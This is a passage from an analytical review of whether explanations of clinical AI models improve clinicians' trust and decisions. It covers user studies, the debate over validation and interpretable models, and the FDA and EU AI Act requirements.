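Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, found no such gain. They tested CORONET, a tool that helps decide whether to admit patients with both cancer and COVID-19. It scores patients from 0 to 3 and recommends admission above 1. Twenty-three healthcare professionals judged five invented patients with the score alone, then five more with the score and an explanation. The explanation included a SHAP bar chart and a plot that showed the patient among earlier patients, including some the model had got wrong.

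Before the test, 20 of the 23 participants said they wanted to know which features contributed to a recommendation. Seeing those features did not significantly change their trust, their satisfaction or their understanding of the model. It also did not affect whether they would use the tool.

These averages don't show that individual answers changed in both directions. With the explanation, five people felt more reassured and eight felt less reassured. Thirteen reported no change in how well they understood when and why the model goes wrong, and four said they understood this less well. With only 23 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest average effect.

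In two of the ten cases, the tool wrongly recommended sending the patient home. Both patients needed admission because of complications or risks of their cancer treatment, which CORONET does not consider. Fifteen of the 23 followed the wrong advice for the patient shown without an explanation, and 11 followed it for the patient shown with one.

Wysocki and colleagues list less automation bias among the benefits of explanations, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference was four people, and its p-value would be 0.125 even on the most favourable assumption about who changed. The two patients also had different problems. A SHAP chart has no bar for something the model leaves out, so participants had to notice for themselves that the cancer treatment was missing.

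The timings have a similar weakness. When participants agreed with the tool, they took a median of 38 seconds with the explanation and 48 without it (p = 0.04). Wysocki and colleagues suggest that the explanation made people surer of what they already believed. They may be right, but practice could also have made participants faster, because the explained cases always came last. Nine participants also rushed, spending less than six minutes on all ten patients.

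### Why the reviews look more favourable

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, found ten studies that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Five reported an increase, two reported that trust could go up or down, and three found no effect or reached no clear conclusion. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias.

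The studies measured different things. One used radiologists' confidence in their own judgement as a stand-in for trust in the AI, although a radiologist can be confident in that judgement and still distrust the software. Another had two participants. The largest study with a positive result asked 295 physicians in Taiwan whether explanations increased their trust. In the chest X-ray experiment, Gaube and colleagues tested 223 physicians on cases and found little or no effect on trust. Asking clinicians about explanations in general may produce a more favourable answer than testing them on cases.

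Both mixed results came from one team that studied prescribing for cancer. Some clinicians skipped explanations that were long or seemed redundant, and others used them only to confirm a decision they had already made. In the later study, clinicians were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify the wrong ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that none of the ten studies tried to establish how much trust was appropriate.

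Newer reviews also mostly report higher trust with explanations. Ud Din and colleagues found that trust or confidence increased in 24 of 33 assessments of medical imaging. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) also reports that trust generally improved, but explanations required more mental effort and studies typically included fewer than 25 clinicians. In contrast, the gestational-age study by Nicolson and colleagues found no significant change in self-reported trust.

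### More trust in the wrong places

Clinicians in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* rated their trust in each of the model's diagnoses. The paper reports that explanations raised trust by 17.5%, but the average score rose only from about 6.7 to 6.95, or roughly 3.5%. The figures probably differ because 17.5% is an average of percentage changes, which counts a rise from 2 to 4 as a 100% increase but a fall from 4 to 2 as only a 50% decrease.

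Clinicians' trust depended far more on whether the model agreed with them than on the explanation. Trust averaged 7.55 when the clinician and the model gave the same diagnosis and 4.80 when they did not. Disagreement was probably a poor reason to trust this model less, because its balanced accuracy was 81% and the clinicians' unaided accuracy was 66%, so the model was probably right in most of the disagreements.

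Explanations increased clinicians' trust, but clinicians trusted uncertain diagnoses as much as confident ones, even though the display showed when the model was uncertain. Average trust was 6.95 when the model was confident and 6.96 when it was not. Clinicians also agreed with 67.9% of the model's wrong diagnoses when they saw explanations and 63.0% when they didn't, though this difference was not significant.

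### What clinicians say they want

Rahman (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The clinicians looked at a system that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead, with explanations from two methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor matched the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but none of the second method's factors did.

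The disagreement did not worry the clinicians much, as long as the alerts were accurate. One nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great" and examine the patient to find the cause. This is a sensible way to use an alarm, because the next step is to examine the patient whatever the explanation contains. It would make less sense for the hip model, because a GP can't confirm its prediction by examining the patient at the time.

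Rahman used only cases in which the alert was correct, so the interviews cannot show how clinicians would react to conflicting explanations of a false alarm. The paper concludes that explanations matter less as clinicians gain experience and get used to a system, but only two of the 14 interviewed mentioned clinical experience as affecting the need for explanations. Eleven said their trust would depend on repeated use and results, but the study interviewed them once and did not follow them over time.

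In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026), 16 staff members at an HIV clinic tried a prototype that displays a patient's risk of viral failure, meaning that treatment no longer controls the virus. Participants mainly wanted an explanation when the predicted risk differed from their own view. One said they wouldn't need to click for more detail if the two matched.

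Reading explanations only after a disagreement saves time, but if the clinician and the model make the same mistake about a patient, nobody opens the explanation. A clinician who does open it may also be looking for a reason to dismiss the model.

The HIV clinicians also wanted explanations they could act on. One gave the example of an explanation that attributed half of a patient's risk to a lack of transport, which the clinic would then try to fix first. But the prototype's explanations came from LIME, a local surrogate method, which cannot show how far the risk would fall if the clinic arranged transport.

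In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) asked 15 cardiovascular professionals in Germany to compare three explanations of the same predicted risk of worsening heart failure. Most preferred SHAP because its chart was intuitive. They valued counterfactuals for suggesting possible actions, though counterfactuals need careful limits before anyone bases treatment on them. They found Anchors, which gives a rule sufficient for the prediction, too superficial.

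In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025), psychologists at a Danish online clinic used a model that suggests which of four treatment programmes suits a new patient. They liked seeing the model's uncertainty and the features for and against each suggestion, but they also asked for continuing data on how well it performed. They were willing to rely on it for low-risk work, such as preparing for an interview.

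Kelly and colleagues distinguish intrinsic trust, which comes from seeing reasoning that makes sense, from extrinsic trust, which comes from the model's past performance. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can produce unwarranted intrinsic trust.

### Ratings and behaviour

What clinicians think of explanations does not reliably predict how clinicians act. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a survey of acute-care staff, 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases trust. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations change decisions. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for patients with sepsis. Depending on the patient, each doctor saw no advice, the doses other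 doctors had chosen, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with the features that most influenced them.

Compared with no advice, the AI's suggestion shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml per hour without the explanation and 85 ml per hour with it. The vasopressor dose shifted by the same amount either way. Afterwards, the doctors rated the explanations at only about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, which fits how little the explanations changed their doses on average. But doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained doses more closely, so Nagendran and colleagues doubt that self-reports are a valid way to assess explanations. Their measure of how closely doctors followed the AI is rough, because a doctor who would have chosen the AI's dose anyway counts as having followed it.

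The blood-product comparison did find a link between ratings and acceptance. The two results may be compatible. If the clinical text raised both ratings and acceptance, they would correlate across the whole study, even if ratings did not predict acceptance among clinicians who saw the same format. Some explanations can change behaviour. *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) found that advice influenced healthcare providers more when it came with an explanation.

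A tool can receive a high trust rating for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Participants in the HIV study gave the prototype an average of 3.96 out of 5 for trust, but it was a mock-up with no model running. The researchers had set the risk levels by hand and told the participants so. The score may reflect a clear layout, familiar laboratory results or goodwill towards the project, but not accurate predictions. Similarly, the clinicians who reviewed the hip-replacement displays preferred the one that depended least on what the model had learned.

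A developer who offers approval ratings as validation has therefore shown, at most, that clinicians like the display. This matters because clinicians will ignore a display they cannot read. To learn whether their trust is deserved, the developer has to include cases the model gets wrong and check that both trust and acceptance fall. The pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* has a suitable design. Clinicians accept or reject a language model's recommendation for each of 21 invented patients and rate their trust in it, and the researchers know which recommendations are correct. Researchers could add real and scrambled explanations to the same design.

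## Should clinicians ask for explanations, or for proof that the model works?

If clinicians' trust in a model is a poor guide to whether the model deserves it, a hospital needs another basis for deciding whether to use the model. It could ask for evidence that the model performs well and improves care, a model simple enough to read, or an explanation of each prediction.

### The case for validation

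In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam published an influential argument against using current explainers for single decisions. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises the argument and replies to it. In that summary, Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but argue that a clinician often can't tell whether the explanation of one prediction is sensible, and falls back on intuition. They would rather see the model rigorously validated by testing it on new patients from many different populations.

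*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes the philosopher Alex London's comparison of AI with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it works. Good clinical evidence that a drug helps a certain group of patients justifies giving it, and London argues that the same standard should apply to a model.

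Cinà and colleagues reply that medicine doesn't treat every tool like a drug. Only specialists may operate radiography machines, because the machines can fail in ways that the user has to control. A more important difference for patient graphs is that a model's inputs depend on local recording habits, whereas a tablet contains the same chemical in every hospital. If a practice starts recording painkillers differently, the hip model's predictions could suddenly change even though the patients are the same, and an earlier trial would not cover the change.

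Cinà and colleagues also call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy, because a hospital can demand both. They add that trials are slow and expensive and often recruit unrepresentative patients, so developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial. This is a good reason to use explanations for screening, but not in place of a trial.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper whose many authors include Ghassemi, argues that experts should certify how well AI systems perform instead of explaining them afterwards, but it accepts that explanation tools are useful for debugging.

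### The unusual patient

Validation that averages results over all patients can miss a serious error in a small group. Suppose researchers test the hip model on 10,000 patients, 100 of whom take a new drug that slows damage to their joints. The model predicts a risk of 0.70 for each of the 100, but only 40 have the operation. The error is 0.30 for these patients and 0.003 when averaged over all 10,000. Researchers would find the error if they checked this group separately, but they would first have to think of checking it. If only five patients took the drug, the model would predict three or four operations and two might take place, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

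The best argument for explaining single predictions is probably that a GP may know something the record omits. Suppose the invented patient took the opioid for broken ribs, not joint pain. If the explainer highlights the opioid, the GP has a specific reason to discount the prediction. However, software that let the GP remove the opioid and rerun the model would be more direct. In the earlier table of predictions, removing it lowers the predicted risk to 0.60, although the shortened record might be out-of-distribution.

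Cinà and colleagues think the objection to explaining single predictions applies mainly to images. In a health record, an item such as body mass index has a clear meaning, so a clinician can judge whether it is a sensible reason for the prediction. But an explanation can be unfaithful to the model even when its items are clearly named, and "hypertension" on the hip displays still puzzled one clinician.

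Lack and colleagues add that people may still accept a wrong prediction even when its explanation is faithful, which fits the experiments with images and written cases.

### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using interpretable models instead of adding a separate explainer to a black box. People can follow the structure of an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, so the model itself serves as the explanation.

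Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US judges use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information, yet a list of three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If staff have a 1% chance of entering each of 130 items wrongly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

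The software that found the three rules looks for the list that minimises

$$\frac{\text{cases classified wrongly}}{\text{all cases}} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the software keeps an extra rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. A rule that corrected predictions only for an unusual group making up 0.5% of patients could lower it by at most half a point, so the software would leave it out. A short model can therefore be wrong about unusual patients too, although a GP who reads the whole list can at least see that it doesn't mention their condition.

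Rudin also argues that a separate explanation can never be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would equal the model and nobody would need the original. This argument is convincing for a surrogate meant to reproduce the whole model, but weaker for an explanation of one prediction. For example, the statement "Without the opioid, the model predicts 0.60" can be exactly true without reproducing anything else the model does.

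Rudin calls it a myth that simple models are less accurate on structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions. The hip and knee studies offer some support, since logistic regression beat the graph model on three of four tasks.

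Simple models are harder to use with long linked records. A simple model can use the order of two events only if developers add that order as a feature. The hip model's 518 codes can form 267,806 ordered pairs, such as "anti-inflammatory, then opioid", and nobody can read a model with thousands of such features. Developers could choose a few dozen pairs with clinicians' help, but they would have to test whether those were enough.

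Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require developers to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. This would take little extra work, and a hospital could apply it now when choosing a model.

Neither rule settles what to do when the black box is better. *Stop comparing spells* (2026) describes two hypothetical models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five understandable variables and has a sensitivity of 75%, while the other uses hundreds of variables and has a sensitivity of 85%. The paper first argues that such gaps often reflect too little work on the interpretable model. The gap may also make less difference than it seems to. If 20 of 1,000 patients have an arrest, the second model detects 17 instead of 15. If it also gave false alarms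 for 15% of the other patients instead of 10%, staff would have to deal with 49 more false alarms. Detecting two more arrests may well be worth the extra alarms, but clinicians can't judge that from sensitivity alone.

Even a readable model can give misleading reasons, as *No silver bullet* (2023) argues. Consider two rules, applied in order:

1. If the patient is over 60 and has osteoarthritis, the risk is high.
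2. Otherwise, if the patient has osteoarthritis and takes an opioid, the risk is high.

For a patient aged 50 with both items, the first rule doesn't apply and the second does. Age makes no difference here, because the same patient would also be high-risk at 65, but someone reading down the list might include it in the reason. Software can quickly remove such redundant conditions from rule lists and decision trees, and the resulting explanations are provably correct, unlike most explanations of a GNN.

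### Explanations for the patient's sake

Others defend explanations by appealing to what patients are owed. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that people need the reasons for a decision in order to challenge it. Lack and colleagues report that some ethicists also think a patient can't give informed consent without knowing the steps an AI system took to reach its output.

An unfaithful explanation can mislead a patient who wants to challenge a decision. Suppose a health service refuses a surgical referral because the predicted risk is 0.10, and the explanation given is that the patient's record doesn't show osteoarthritis. The patient gets the record corrected, but the prediction stays at 0.10 because the model relied on how rarely the patient saw a doctor. The patient has challenged the wrong reason and may give up. A list of the inputs and a right to have the model run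 again would have helped this patient more.

*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (2024) argues that knowing how an algorithm reached a decision does not justify accepting it, so even a faithful explanation may not be enough. For example, telling a patient that the model used their prescriptions gives them no reason to believe that an operation would help.

*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) suggests that informed consent should include telling patients what the system recommends, how confident it is in practical terms, where it is known to perform poorly, and what the alternatives are. Validation provides the information about confidence and poor performance, while a feature attribution provides none of the four, so informed consent is a better argument for validation than for explainers.

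### Development, audit and the bedside

Distinguishing between the uses of explanations reduces much of the disagreement. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey which found that organisations often used explanations for internal troubleshooting rather than showing them to users. *Clinical deployment environments* (2022) recommends explanations for developers, risk managers and auditors, but accepts that explanations can't yet establish whether a particular recommendation is correct.

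| Use | What the explanation is for | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Finding possible shortcuts | The explainer finds planted shortcuts, and developers test each suspicion separately |
| Audit | Comparing what the model uses in different groups of patients | The explainer's error rates are known and similar in each group |
| Bedside | Deciding how far to follow one prediction | The explanation is faithful and stable for such patients, and clinicians decide better with it than with the prediction alone |

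During development, an explanation only has to suggest something to test. Rudin describes a neural network that picked up the word "portable" on chest X-rays, which indicates the type of machine, not the state of the lungs. Developers who suspect this can spend an afternoon covering the word and checking whether the predictions change, so they lose little time if they are wrong.

An explainer can be accurate enough for an audit but too unreliable for a consultation. Suppose a model uses hypertension for 30% of patients in practice A and 10% in practice B. The explainer highlights hypertension for 80% of the patients for whom the model uses it, and wrongly for 10% of the others. It will highlight hypertension for 31% of patients in practice A (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10) and 17% in practice B (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10). An auditor with 1,000 patients from each practice would easily see that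 the model uses hypertension more often in practice A. But when a clinician in practice B sees hypertension highlighted for a patient, the chance that the model used it is 47% (0.08 / 0.17).

The audit works only if the explainer is wrong equally often in both practices. If the explainer tends to highlight hypertension in long records, and practice A has longer records, the auditor could find a difference between the practices that exists only in the explanations.

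### What US guidance asks for

US law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. The FDA's current guidance on how it interprets these conditions is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the law in other ways.

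To meet the condition on independent review, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling include:

- the intended users and patients
- the inputs, with their relevance and the required data quality
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data.

The FDA does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet this condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for the review.

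One of the guidance's examples comes close to requiring an explanation. A program trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites uses the patient's record and the radiologist's report to suggest follow-up options after a mammogram. The FDA would still regulate it as a device, because clinicians can't see which inputs it uses, whether the validation data were independent, or which "key variables" influenced the recommendation.

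The guidance contains no test of whether the variables on the screen are the ones the model used. It mentions usability testing, which can show that clinicians understand a list but not that the list is faithful. The law arguably implicitly requires faithfulness, since nobody can review the basis for a recommendation from a list of reasons the model didn't use. But without a test, an unfaithful explanation could help software qualify for the exemption.

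Software that analyses medical images, heart traces or genetic sequences cannot qualify for the exemption, however well its output is explained, because another condition excludes it. Graph models of tissue slides would therefore remain devices. The hip model might qualify, because it uses coded records and predicts risk over years. The FDA says it does not intend to enforce device requirements for a comparable tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from a few clinical measurements, if the tool meets the other conditions. It would still oversee a version that predicted events within 24 hours.

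### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The law firm Taylor Wessing considers it settled that these include AI-enabled medical devices, following a political agreement in May 2026. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has postponed the duties. According to National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as employment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) says the European Commission must specify which duties may be limited for some of these products, so the final requirements for devices could be lighter.

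Two of the postponed articles concern what clinicians can understand. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the accuracy found in testing and, where applicable, describe any features that help explain the output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias and override the system.

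Neither article sets a test or a minimum score for faithfulness, although Article 13 requires accuracy figures. A hospital could still reasonably argue that nobody can interpret an output "correctly" using an unfaithful explanation. Rudin raised the same doubt about earlier European rules, which left unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful.

Article 86 gives people a narrow right to an explanation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, which reproduces the text, the right applies when a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. A hospital might be able to explain both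 without using an explainer.

The July 2026 text of the European Commission's *Article 86* confirms that the right is also limited to systems listed in Annex III. Most medical devices are high-risk because of product law and are not on that list, although software for emergency triage is. Ankolekar's claim that the AI Act gives patients a legal basis for demanding transparency about AI in their care is therefore too broad for a tool like the hip model.

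Such a patient might seek an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain decisions based solely on automated processing. But a GP normally makes the final decision about a referral. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, because the human oversight meant to protect patients can weaken their claim to an explanation. A patient whose GP copied the model's answer without thinking might have no more right to an explanation than a patient whose GP weighed it carefully.
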